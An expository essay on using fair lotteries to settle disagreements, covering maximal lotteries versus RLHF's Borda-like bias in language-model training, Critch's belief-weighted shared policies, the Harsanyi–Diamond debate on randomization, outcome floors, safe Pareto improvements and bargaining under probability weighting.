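A linear program works for three colors but not for all the answers that a language model could write. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects maximal lotteries to a training method that works with that many options.

They start from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on people's preferences. One model learns from people's comparisons how to score answers, and a second learns to produce answers with high scores. Under idealized conditions, the scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose two voters rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF then favors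 red, although a majority ranks blue first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure. It is less clearly a failure in a bargain, because two of the five voters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable compromises, which parties who need everyone's consent may want.

The central theorem of *Jackpot!* concerns a game between two policies, π and π′, where π(a) is the probability that policy π gives answer a:

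maximize over π the minimum over π′ of Σ π(a) [P(a ≻ b) + ½P(a ~ b)] π′(b)

Here P(a ≻ b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and P(a ~ b) is the share who are indifferent. The solution is the maximal lottery, because the game has the same solution as one played with the margins. The expression in brackets equals one half plus half the margin, measured as a share of the population, and adding or multiplying by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. As a corollary, developers can use people's recorded choices, provided that those who are indifferent choose at random.

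A family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback implements this game. The name refers to Nash's equilibrium, not to his bargaining solution. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a reward equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the others. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more frequent, and the process repeats.

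In the color cycle, when a model mostly answers "red", "green" scores higher because most people prefer green to red. Once the model mostly answers "green", "blue" scores higher. The model may keep cycling through the colors, so the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all its successive versions.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary voters and asked the model for its favorite color. With the five voters above, the RLHF model answered "red" almost every time, and the self-play model "blue". When the researchers removed green, both models answered "blue", so an option with no chance of winning had changed the result of RLHF. With a symmetric three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each color about 33 percent of the time, while the RLHF model always gave green.

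These results confirm the theory, but only for one question with three possible answers. The last result is also weaker than it looks, because self-play training included a bonus for varied answers, and a tenth of each batch was an even sample of the three colors. Both push the model towards equal frequencies, which are the correct answer in a symmetric cycle. The cycle with probabilities 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9 would have been a harder test. However, the bonus did not stop the model from settling on blue in the first experiment, so it cannot have dominated the training.

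Halpern and colleagues report a stronger theoretical argument for the method. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. For large η, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times the average utility from a maximal lottery, and no other rule using the same data can guarantee a better ratio. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ratio can be at least about η in the worst case. Even the guarantee for maximal lotteries is weak, because at η = 20 the lottery may provide only about a tenth of the best possible average utility.

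Developers of deployed systems usually penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, which also pulls the probabilities away from those that the comparisons alone would give. Adding an exact copy of an option leaves a maximal lottery's result unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. If a population is evenly split between two policies, every lottery over them is maximal. If someone then adds a slightly improved copy of one policy, and it gains just one more voter against the other policy, the copy receives all the probability. Parties who choose a lottery this way would need rules about who may add options.

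A trained model also makes a new random draw for each answer. For a dispatcher, this would mean step-by-step randomization, unless the engineers made it keep its first choice.

### Parties with different beliefs

So far, the parties have agreed about how likely each outcome is under each policy. Critch studies two parties who want different things and also hold different beliefs about the world, and who must agree on a policy for a machine that acts for both. He assumes that the machine can draw one policy at the start and keep to it, which makes the set of expected outcomes convex. A policy is then Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes

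w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, where each party's expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs.

Critch then shows that after the machine has made some observations, such a policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to those observations. This shifts priority toward whoever predicted them better. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights keep their original ratio.

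In his example, a robot will give a cake to Alice or Bob, or split it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake gives each 20, and a fair draw for the whole cake gives each an expected value of 15.

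A robot that always uses the same weights cannot reproduce this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake. Bob gets all of it if her weight is lower, and she does if it is higher. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot may either split the cake or give it all to the favored party, but the other party can expect no more than 20. A robot with shifting weights starts with a weight of 1/2 for each party. When it sees red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she counts nine times as much as Bob and gets the cake.

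The district could make a similar agreement. Suppose the residents are 80 percent sure that some statistic will rise, the factories are 80 percent sure that it will fall, and the statistic doesn't affect what the policies are worth to either side. They agree to run policy A if it rises and policy B if it falls. Each side then expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, compared with 0.6 from the fair draw. The parties can add this conditional policy to their list and solve the Nash program as before, with each side using its own beliefs to calculate its utilities. The Nash product rises from 0.36 to about 0.71, and the best agreement no longer includes a random draw.

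The Nash program also supplies the lottery probabilities that Critch's weights leave undetermined when several policies tie for the highest weighted sum, as A and B do in the district under equal weights and shared beliefs. Critch describes targeting a specific pair of expected utilities as an open problem, and suggests adjusting the utilities slightly to avoid ties.

The gains from betting exist only in the parties' expectations. Whatever the statistic turns out to be, the district ends up with A or B and a total utility of 1.2, as it would after a coin toss. In the cake example, the bet lowers the total from 40 to 30, because one person gets a whole cake instead of two people getting half each. Alice and Bob both accept the bet because each thinks the other is wrong.

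Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. Alice might then do better to give up some control over the machine in exchange for Bob's information.

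## Promises before the draw and promises after it

Under the fair draw between policies A and B, the residents' body and the factory association each have an expected utility of 0.6. After the draw, one side has 1 and the other has 0.2. Policy C, the compromise they agreed to give up, would have given each side 0.55, so the loser is 0.35 worse off than under C and the winner is 0.45 better off.

The agreement guarantees each side the lottery's probabilities, but neither side can count on more than the value of the policy it likes least. Even that value is not guaranteed, because it is an average. Policy A is worth 0.2 to the factories across all the winters they might face, and a hard winter could leave them with less.

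Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two ways for a society to judge such a prospect. An ex ante criterion respects the preferences that everyone shares before the result is known. An ex post criterion respects the preferences that everyone shares among final outcomes, and ranks gambles over those outcomes by some principle of rational choice. The two can clash over the district's draw. An arbitrator who multiplies the two sides' utilities in each outcome, and then averages the products, scores policy C at 0.3025 and the fair draw at 0.2. She would choose C, although both sides prefer the draw. An arbitrator who adds the utilities avoids the clash, because the draw totals 1.2 and C totals 1.1.

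Mongin and Pivato explain that a society can adopt both criteria under risk, when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but not under uncertainty, when people may hold different beliefs. In Critch's cake example of this problem, Alice and Bob both prefer a bet that lowers their combined utility whatever color the robot sees.

### Whether a coin toss can be better than its results

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem showing that, under three conditions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992) set out these conditions in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. Every individual follows the expected utility rule, society's ranking of lotteries follows it too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

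In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the second condition. In his example, a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person (1, 0), or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two people count equally, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good for society. The expected utility rule includes an *independence axiom*, which says that swapping one possible result of a lottery for an equally good one cannot change the lottery's value. Swapping (0, 1) for (1, 0) turns the coin toss into a certain gift to the first person, so the toss must be exactly as good as the gift. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

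A and B have the same total utility in the district. Harsanyi's side holds that the fair draw is exactly as good as running A outright, while Diamond's side holds that the draw is better. Both sides can agree that the draw is better than C.

The two rules differ in practice when A and B are not quite tied. The relative utilitarian rule selects policy A with certainty once A is worth more than 0.2 to the factories, whereas the Nash rule gives B some probability until A is worth about 0.556. If A were worth 0.5 to the factories, the Nash lottery would still select B one time in eight, which would lower total expected utility from 1.5 to 1.4625.

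Epstein and Segal show what a consistent version of Diamond's view looks like. They give up the independence axiom but keep a weaker requirement, by which swapping the probabilities of a draw between two equally good options, say from 1/3 and 2/3 to 2/3 and 1/3, makes no difference. They then add a requirement that contradicts independence. If society is indifferent between two options, but some people prefer one and others prefer the other, a fair draw must be strictly better than either. Together with standard conditions, these requirements hold if and only if social welfare is a quadratic function of expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and favors averages over extremes. For two parties with positive utilities, one such family is

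W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with λ at least 0 and below 1

At λ = 0, W is twice the product of the expected utilities, so in the district it ranks lotteries the same way the Nash rule does. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of their sum, and the preference for the draw over A or B shrinks to zero. The match holds only for two parties, because a product of three or more utilities is not quadratic.

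### The case for a rational arbitrator

Peitler defends Harsanyi's side with his "no benefit of randomization" axiom, arguing that no one who follows the expected utility rule values a gamble more than its best possible outcome.

The argument assumes that a group should obey the same rule as a person. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reason that since individuals are assumed to be rational, a method of combining their preferences should preserve that rationality. This step from person to group is open to doubt. A person who tosses a coin for herself can reasonably ignore what would have happened had it landed the other way. But when a group tosses a coin, the loser may have good reason to care whether he had a chance, because that is part of how the group treated him.

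The axiom also applies less directly to a bargain than to an arbitrator's decision. The residents rank A first, the draw second and B last, and the factories rank them in the opposite order, so neither side prefers the draw to both A and B. They settle on the draw because each can veto the other's favorite, and agreeing to it doesn't require a shared ranking of all the options.

For Peitler, fairness means giving every party equal consideration, not necessarily equal expected outcomes. He finds a similar idea at the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5 percent of cases. That figure is weak support because commercial arbitrators usually have to determine which side has the better claim, whereas Diamond's example starts from equal claims.

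He also tries to explain why a coin toss seems attractive even if his axiom is right. One reason is that it breaks ties. His theory allows an arbitrator who is indifferent between A and B to toss a coin. This explanation applies to the district as it stands but not to the near-ties, where his rule selects one policy with certainty.

Another reason is protection against bias. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else could guard against "partiality and oppression". Peitler replies that his arbitrator is unbiased by assumption. This is enough to defend his axiom, but parties who have to appoint a real arbitrator cannot assume that the arbitrator is unbiased.

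### Counting the procedure as part of the outcome

People may also care how they won or lost. Peitler accepts that someone may be better off losing a public coin toss than seeing the good go straight to a rival, and that the winner may also feel better about winning by a toss. In that case, the public toss leads to different outcomes from a direct award, and a rational arbitrator can strictly prefer the toss.

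If, in the district example, losing a fair public draw is worth 0.03 more to a party than having the same policy imposed on it, the two possible results are worth (1, 0.23) and (0.23, 1). The total is 1.23 either way, compared with 1.2 when someone imposes A or B. Even an arbitrator who simply adds utilities now prefers the draw, and she breaks no axiom of expected utility. Experiments can test whether people value fair draws this way.

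To isolate the disputed question, Peitler asks readers to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret, so that nobody gains any satisfaction from the procedure. He doubts that the toss would still seem worth giving up rationality for. The secret toss tests intuitions but doesn't model what the district would do, because parties who distrust each other need a draw they can all observe.

Someone could also hold that a fair procedure matters even if nobody's welfare depends on it. Epstein and Segal cite the philosopher John Broome for such a theory of fairness. On such a view, "the factories lost after an equal chance" and "the factories never had a chance" are different outcomes, even if the association feels the same about both. A critic can object that anyone could defend any preference by describing the outcomes more finely, so the expected utility rule would no longer rule anything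 out. The finer description therefore needs a justification, such as equal claims to a good, and a party's wish to see the coin land on its edge would not qualify.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose a society would rather toss a coin than give the good to the first person, and the coin then favors the first person. The society seems to face the original choice again. The same reasoning would make it toss again, and so on forever.

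Epstein and Segal answer that the two people no longer have equal claims after the toss. A consistent society remembers what it has already given up. Let q be the result that did not occur and α the probability it had. After the draw, society should prefer r to s exactly when it would have preferred, before the draw,

αq + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)s

In the district, the rule leads an arbitrator who uses the Nash product to keep the result of the draw. Suppose the fair draw selects A and she considers drawing again. If she ignores the past, A scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and a new draw scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she draws again. If she follows the rule and averages each option with the forgone policy B, keeping A gives (0.6, 0.6) and scores 0.36. A new draw gives (0.4, 0.8) and scores 0.32, and switching to C gives (0.375, 0.775) and scores about 0.29, so she keeps A.

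Whether the planner remembers the draw also determines whether the loser is compensated afterwards. In an example by Epstein and Segal, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, a planner who forgot it would give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. A planner who remembers the toss would keep to the original division.

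Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended the same kind of memory for individuals whose preferences depart from expected utility. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his reply to critics who call such people inconsistent. He replies that the critics' arguments assume *consequentialism*, the principle that only what can still happen matters to a choice, and that people who reject expected utility reject a version of this principle. Epstein and Segal think the case for memory is even stronger for societies, because overturning the result of a draw would probably destroy the decision maker's credibility.

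The reply answers the objection about endless tossing, but it implies that two districts with identical parties and identical policies may now have to act differently because one held a draw last year. That will seem strange to anyone who believes that only future welfare counts, but not to anyone who thinks agreements create obligations. A losing party that wants to reopen the deal has to argue against the view that agreements create obligations.

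### Luck that came before the draw

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi also asked in 1975 why an official lottery should be any fairer than the lottery of birth and life history. If chance has already determined people's circumstances, an artificial draw seems superfluous. One of his examples is a policy of reallocating genes among people at random, which few would consider a moral improvement over accepting the genes people were born with.

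Epstein and Segal agree about the genes. Their fairness requirement calls for a draw only when society is indifferent between the options. Once nature has assigned the genes, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, and a second draw would lower social welfare. They use the example against Harsanyi, because a society that only adds up utilities would be indifferent to the reallocation. If an organ swap had no cost or risk, that society would also be indifferent between leaving a failed organ with the person who has it and forcing a randomly chosen stranger to trade a healthy one for it.

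Suppose, though, that a country must send one of two people to war, and they differ only in eye color. A rule of drafting the green-eyed person is itself a lottery when viewed from before birth. Under the theory, society should hold a new draw if it is indifferent between drafting the two, but the theory does not settle whether society should be indifferent. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that they leave open both the starting time and the weights people have at that time.

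The disagreement point records what each side can get now, but not whether either side deserves compensation for earlier luck, so negotiators in the district would have to settle that question themselves. If the old dispatch had favored homes for ten years because of where someone happened to build the substations, the factory association could argue that its members had already lost one draw. The residents could reply that both sides agreed to bargain from a situation that included the substations.

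### A floor under every result

Parties who worry about the losing side can put a limit into the agreement itself. They set a floor f and admit policy i to the lottery only if

uⱼ(i) ≥ f for every party j

They then apply their bargaining rule to the policies that remain. In the district, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same results.

| Floor for both sides | Policies that remain | Agreement | Expected utility for each side | Lowest utility after the draw |
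|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | A, B, C | Fair draw between A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.55 | C | C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Above 0.55 | None | None | 0 | 0 |

A floor of 0.2 changes nothing, because A and B already meet it. A floor of 0.3 excludes both of them and lowers each side's expected result from 0.6 to 0.55, but it also raises the worst result from 0.2 to 0.55, which many organizations would consider a good trade. A floor of 0.6 rules out every policy, so the parties should look at the list of policies before they agree on a number.

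How much expected utility the parties lose by adopting a floor depends on which intermediate options the list lacks. Suppose the engineers found milder versions of A and B, worth (0.85, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.85), perhaps by letting the unfavored side go first once a shortage has lasted several hours. A fair draw between these is worth 0.6 to each side and leaves neither below 0.35, so a floor of 0.3 would not reduce either side's expected utility. When several lotteries offer the same expected utilities, the parties can choose the one whose components differ least.

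They can also limit the chance of a bad result instead of ruling it out. If each side accepts a probability r of ending below 0.3, the best equal agreement gives A and B a probability of r each and C the rest. Each side then expects 0.55 + 0.1r, for r up to one half. At r = 0.2, C runs 60 percent of the time and each side expects 0.57.

A natural floor for each party is what it would get without an agreement, because a party that gets less after the draw would have been better off not signing. The floor matters if the old manual dispatch is worth 0.3 to the factories. The Nash lottery without a floor then gives A a probability of 31 percent, and the factories' expected payoff before the draw is 0.75. But if the draw selects A, they get 0.2, less than the 0.3 they would get without an agreement.

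Excluding A leaves B and C, and the Nash lottery between them selects B with a probability of about 51 percent. The factories' expectation rises to 0.78, and the residents' falls from 0.45 to 0.37. In this case the floor protects only the factories and leaves the residents worse off. Because a clause that looks like a safeguard can also redistribute the gains, parties should negotiate the floor together with the probabilities.

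### Fair chances and limited envy

Researchers in fair division look for "best of both worlds" results, which combine a fair lottery with a limit on how unfair any single outcome can be. The limit is often on envy, where one party would rather have what another party received.

Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, study a rule that supplies a simple result of this kind. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 1979 for dividing n indivisible items among n parties. Every party gets the same budget of imaginary money and buys probabilities of receiving items, at prices that make demand equal supply. Each party's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each item's. The result is as follows:

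For any n parties with expected utilities over n items, there is a lottery in which no party prefers another's probabilities to its own before the draw, and each party receives exactly one item after it. Removing the envied party's item would eliminate any envy that remains after the draw.

The first part holds because all parties have the same budget and face the same prices, so each could have bought any other party's probabilities. The second part depends on Birkhoff's theorem. Any square table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of tables that match every party with one item, and the lottery uses those weights as its probabilities.

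We can find them by taking any matching in which every pair has a positive probability and giving it a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities. We then subtract that weight from the probability of each pair in the matching, and repeat until nothing remains. Each round reduces at least one entry of the table to zero, so the process ends.

The guarantee after the draw is modest, as an example in Aziz and Brown shows. The first party values two items at 3 and 2, and the second values them at 1 and 0. Under the Hylland–Zeckhauser rule, a coin toss decides who gets which item, so the parties' expected values are 2.5 and 0.5. Half the time, the second party gets the item it values at 0.

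Without the limit of one item each, the Nash rule would give the second party a 5/6 chance of the first item and leave everything else to the first party. The expected values would be 2.5 and 0.83. The second party would receive nothing in one draw out of six. It would still end with zero value less often than under the rule that guarantees it an item, so a limit on envy is no substitute for a guaranteed minimum utility.

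The result applies when an AI system allocates separate things to separate parties, such as maintenance slots to three factories. Policies A and B each govern the whole district, so neither side receives an item that the other could envy. A floor is the more useful protection in that case.

### Replacing a fight with a draw

Some draws leave no one worse off than before, whatever the result. Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over a territory worth 1 to each. War would do 0.3 worth of damage to each, and both know the first country would win with probability 0.6. They agree to hold a draw with the same chances of winning.

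| | War | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| First country wins (60%) | (0.7, −0.3) | (1, 0) |
| Second country wins (40%) | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Expected utilities | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Whether a country wins or loses, it does better in the draw than it would with the same result in the war. The chances of winning are the same in both, so each country also does better on average. An independent draw could still favor the second country when the first would have won the war, but nobody can know that beforehand. Replacing the draw with a sufficiently accurate simulation of the war would remove this difference.

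Agreements like this are examples of *safe Pareto improvements*, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes them as changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on a fair split, because the draw leaves their chances unchanged and only removes the harm of fighting.

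The district's fair draw is not a safe improvement on policy C, because the loser gets 0.2 instead of 0.55. The draw would be a safe improvement if the two sides were otherwise going to fight in court for control of the dispatcher, with even chances of winning and legal costs of 0.15 each. The court fight would end at (0.85, 0.05) or (0.05, 0.85), and the draw would give both the winner and the loser 0.15 more.

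If the countries disagree about who would win, no draw can match both estimates, but both countries may still accept one. Suppose each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would do each 0.3 in damage. Each then expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from war and 0.5 from a fair draw, so both accept the draw. If the damage were only 0.1, each would expect 0.6 from war and refuse. Some draw is acceptable to both as long as their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus their combined damage from war.

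A party that knows a draw will replace the war also has less reason to make concessions during the talks, so it may demand more. DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to join such an arrangement only if doing so does not invite higher demands. One possible condition is that a party demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. A stricter condition is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. A party that always asks for 60 percent meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 percent had it known the counterpart would stay out.

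The parties may also insist on different improvements and so recreate the original conflict. DiGiovanni cites a 2024 paper he co-wrote that gives conditions under which the parties would independently choose compatible improvements. Each party would then do at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the district, full concession is worth 0.2 to either side, so failed talks would be worth at least 0.2 to each instead of 0. A draw that selects A and B with a probability of 1/6 each, and otherwise leaves the system off, gives each side an expected value of exactly 0.2.

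Those conditions are demanding. The parties commit at the same time, each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and neither expects the other to punish it for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

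## When parties do not weigh gambles by expected utility

The fair draw between policies A and B is worth 0.6 to each side only if both sides value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its results. Many people do not, for example because they give extra weight to certainty. Such a party may prefer policy C, which gives it 0.55 for sure, and then the draw no longer improves on C for everyone.

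### Probability weighting

*Rank-dependent utility* is a standard model of such parties. It keeps a utility u for each result but replaces the probabilities with decision weights. A *weighting function* w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If a gamble gives x with probability p, and a worse result y otherwise, the party values it at

w(p) × u(x) + (1 − w(p)) × u(y)

When w(p) = p for every p, this is expected utility. If a gamble has more than two results, the party ranks them from best to worst, and each result gets the weight

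w(probability of this result or a better one) − w(probability of a better one)

The ranking makes the weights add up to 1. If a party instead transformed each probability separately and counted one half as 0.42, it would value a coin toss between two equally good policies at 84 percent of the value of either one.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a widely used formula for w in their 1992 paper on cumulative prospect theory:

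w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at about 0.61 from people's choices among gambles for monetary gains. At that value, a probability of 0.1 counts as 0.19, 0.5 as 0.42, and 0.9 as 0.71. People who fit the formula overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones.

### Why the fair draw can lose to the compromise

Suppose both sides weight probabilities this way, and the utilities of A, B and C measure what each policy is worth when it runs for certain. For the residents' body, A is the better result of the fair draw, so it gets a weight of 0.42 and B gets 0.58. The draw is worth

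0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.536

The factory association gets the same value with A and B exchanged. Policy C is still worth 0.55 because it involves no draw, so both sides now prefer it.

The margin is small. The draw beats C if a probability of one half gets a weight above 0.4375, which happens in this formula when γ is above about 0.65. We therefore cannot tell from an average estimated from other people's choices whether a particular association would refuse the draw.

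Changing the probabilities doesn't help if both sides have γ = 0.61.

| Probability of A | Values to residents and factories under expected utility | Values with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |
| 75% | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.65, 0.43) |
| 50% | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.54, 0.54) |
| 25% | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.43, 0.65) |
| 0% | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |

Under expected utility, the two values always add up to 1.2, so the lotteries lie on a straight line between A and B. With the weighting formula,

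w(p) + w(1 − p) = (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1 − 1/γ)

For γ = 0.61, this is below 1 whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The values then add up to less than 1.2, and the line becomes a curve that bends towards (0, 0). The parties can no longer reach the edge of the convex hull between A and B. A preliminary draw to choose between two lotteries doesn't fill the gap, because for these parties it is just another lottery with different probabilities.

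Adding C to the lottery doesn't help either. The lottery that picks A and B with probability 3/8 each and C with probability 1/4 was attractive because it kept the lines near capacity for only 25 hours a year on average. Each side now gives its best result a weight of 0.36, C a weight of 0.13 and its worst result a weight of 0.51, so the lottery is worth 0.532 to each side instead of 0.5875. Running C outright is better for both and brings the lines near capacity for only 10 hours a year. With these weights, no lottery over the three policies beats C for both sides.

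Several earlier tools fail along with the convex hull. The linear program for finding a better lottery and the limit on how many policies a lottery needs both rely on averaging utilities. Nash's argument for his product rule also assumes a convex set of outcomes.

The way negotiators measure utilities also matters. They often ask a party which gamble between its favorite policy and no agreement would be just as good as policy C. Suppose a party with γ = 0.61 answers "a 55 percent chance of my favorite". Its utility for C is then w(0.55), or about 0.45, not 0.55. If it answers 20 percent for its less favored policy, that policy's utility is w(0.2), or about 0.26. With these utilities, the fair draw is worth 0.57 and easily beats C. The same figures, 0.2 and 0.55, can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on which question the party was asked.

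### Parties who like gambles

A weighting function can also make the draw more attractive. If w(p) is the square root of p, a probability of one half gets a weight of 0.71, and the fair draw is worth 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.77 to each side. The curve of lotteries then bends outward, beyond the convex hull. A new deterministic compromise worth 0.7 to each side would lose to the draw, although it would win under expected utility, where the draw is worth 0.6.

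A party with rank-dependent utility likes the draw because it gives a lot of weight to the chance of winning, but it never values a gamble above its best result. On Diamond's view of fairness, by contrast, a coin toss can be better than both of its results.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, study risk-averse and risk-loving parties who divide a sum of money and may agree on a lottery over divisions. They use Menahem Yaari's *dual theory*, in which a party's utility is the amount of money it gets and its attitude to risk depends only on its probability weighting function. A convex function, which curves upward like p², makes the party risk-averse, and a concave one, like the square root, makes it risk-loving.

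When two risk-averse parties divide a sum, lotteries add nothing to what they can achieve by dividing it with certainty. The Nash solution gives each party half, however strong their aversion. When both are risk-loving, they do best with a lottery that gives the whole sum to one of them. If both weight each probability by its square root, the Nash solution is a fair draw for the whole sum, which each party values at 0.71 of the sum, compared with 0.5 for an equal split.

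Suppose the first party becomes more risk-loving and weights probabilities by the fourth root instead. The Nash solution now maximizes p^(1/4) × (1 − p)^(1/2), where p is the first party's chance of winning, so that chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A party that values each chance more highly needs a smaller chance to reach a given value, and the product rule gives some of the difference to the other side.

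Volij and Winter point out that expected utility gives the reverse pattern. Two risk-loving parties get a fair draw however much each likes risk, while two risk-averse parties agree on a riskless division that gives more to the less risk-averse one. Volij and Winter find the second result puzzling because the agreement depends on the parties' attitudes to risk even though it involves no risk.

### Replacing the product with objections

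Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, restated the Nash solution so that it also applies to parties who don't follow expected utility. Their version, the *ordinal Nash solution*, needs only each party's ranking of lotteries.

The definition describes an argument in which either side can threaten to walk away. Let ⟨p, L⟩ be a gamble that gives agreement L with probability p and no agreement otherwise. An agreement L* is an ordinal Nash outcome if the following holds for every p, every alternative L, and either party in the role of objector:

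if the objector prefers ⟨p, L⟩ to L*, the other party finds ⟨p, L*⟩ at least as good as L

Whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get L instead of L*, the other would run the same risk to keep L*.

The draw that picks A with probability 3/4, worth 0.8 to the residents and 0.4 to the factories, fails this test even under expected utility. Suppose the factories demand a fair draw and accept a 30 percent risk that the talks collapse. Their demand is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to them, more than the 0.4 on offer. The objection succeeds because the residents would get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by holding out at the same risk, less than the 0.6 they would get by giving in.

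The fair draw survives because the factories would hold out against policy A at every p at which the residents would risk a breakdown to get it. The residents would take that risk only if p were above 0.6, since the draw already gives them 0.6. The factories would hold out for any p of at least 1/3, because p × 0.6 would then be at least the 0.2 they get from A.

The same reasoning shows where Nash's product comes from. If no agreement is worth 0 to both, the objector is willing to insist on L whenever p is above u₁(L*) / u₁(L). The other party is willing to hold out whenever p is at least u₂(L) / u₂(L*). Every objection has an answer only if the second number is no larger than the first, which means

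u₁(L*) × u₂(L*) ≥ u₁(L) × u₂(L)

The product therefore shows whether either party could win a contest of threats. If the parties do not weigh gambles by expected utility, it still makes sense to ask whether either could win, but the product may no longer show the answer.

Probability weighting can also make the test very hard to pass. If both sides in the district have γ = 0.61, the fair draw fails because both prefer C, but C fails too. Suppose the residents demand a draw that picks A with probability 0.6, at a 1.5 percent risk of breakdown. Even with that risk, they value the demand at 0.553, slightly more than C. The factories value giving in at 0.496 and holding out for C at the same risk at 0.489, so they prefer to give in. C fails because the small risk of breakdown takes about 11 percent off the value of a certain agreement but only about 5 percent off the value of a draw that was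 already risky. C would pass if the sides could propose only deterministic policies.

Whether an ordinal Nash outcome exists depends on the parties' preferences and on what they can propose. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, report that Rubinstein and colleagues proved that exactly one exists in their setting. Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for such an outcome to exist and be unique.

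For two parties who divide a dollar and have smooth weighting functions, Houba and colleagues derive a simple formula. The ordinal Nash solution maximizes

u₁(x₁)^(w₂′(1)) × u₂(x₂)^(w₁′(1))

where x₁ and x₂ are the shares and w′(1) is the slope of a party's weighting function at certainty. A party's bargaining power thus depends on how much the other party dislikes the first small departure from certainty. Only this slope matters because, when a party asks for slightly more, it can justify only a slight risk of breakdown.

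In one model, a disappointment-averse party weights a probability p as p / (1 + (1 − p)β). With β = 1, it weights one half as one third, and the weighting function's slope at certainty is 2. If this party divides a dollar with a party that follows expected utility, and both value money linearly, the ordinal Nash solution gives the disappointment-averse party one third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which selects the division that each party finds as good as the same chance p of getting the whole dollar, gives it about 41 percent. The Nash formula does not cover Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function w, whose slope at certainty is infinite.

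With more than two parties, the threats become harder to analyze. In *Bargaining and boldness*, Burgos, Grant and Kajii let parties take turns making offers, with a risk of breakdown after each refusal. If preferences are smooth, then as that risk becomes very small, the parties reach an outcome at which they are all equally willing to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement. Under the same smoothness condition, any ordinal Nash solution also has this property.

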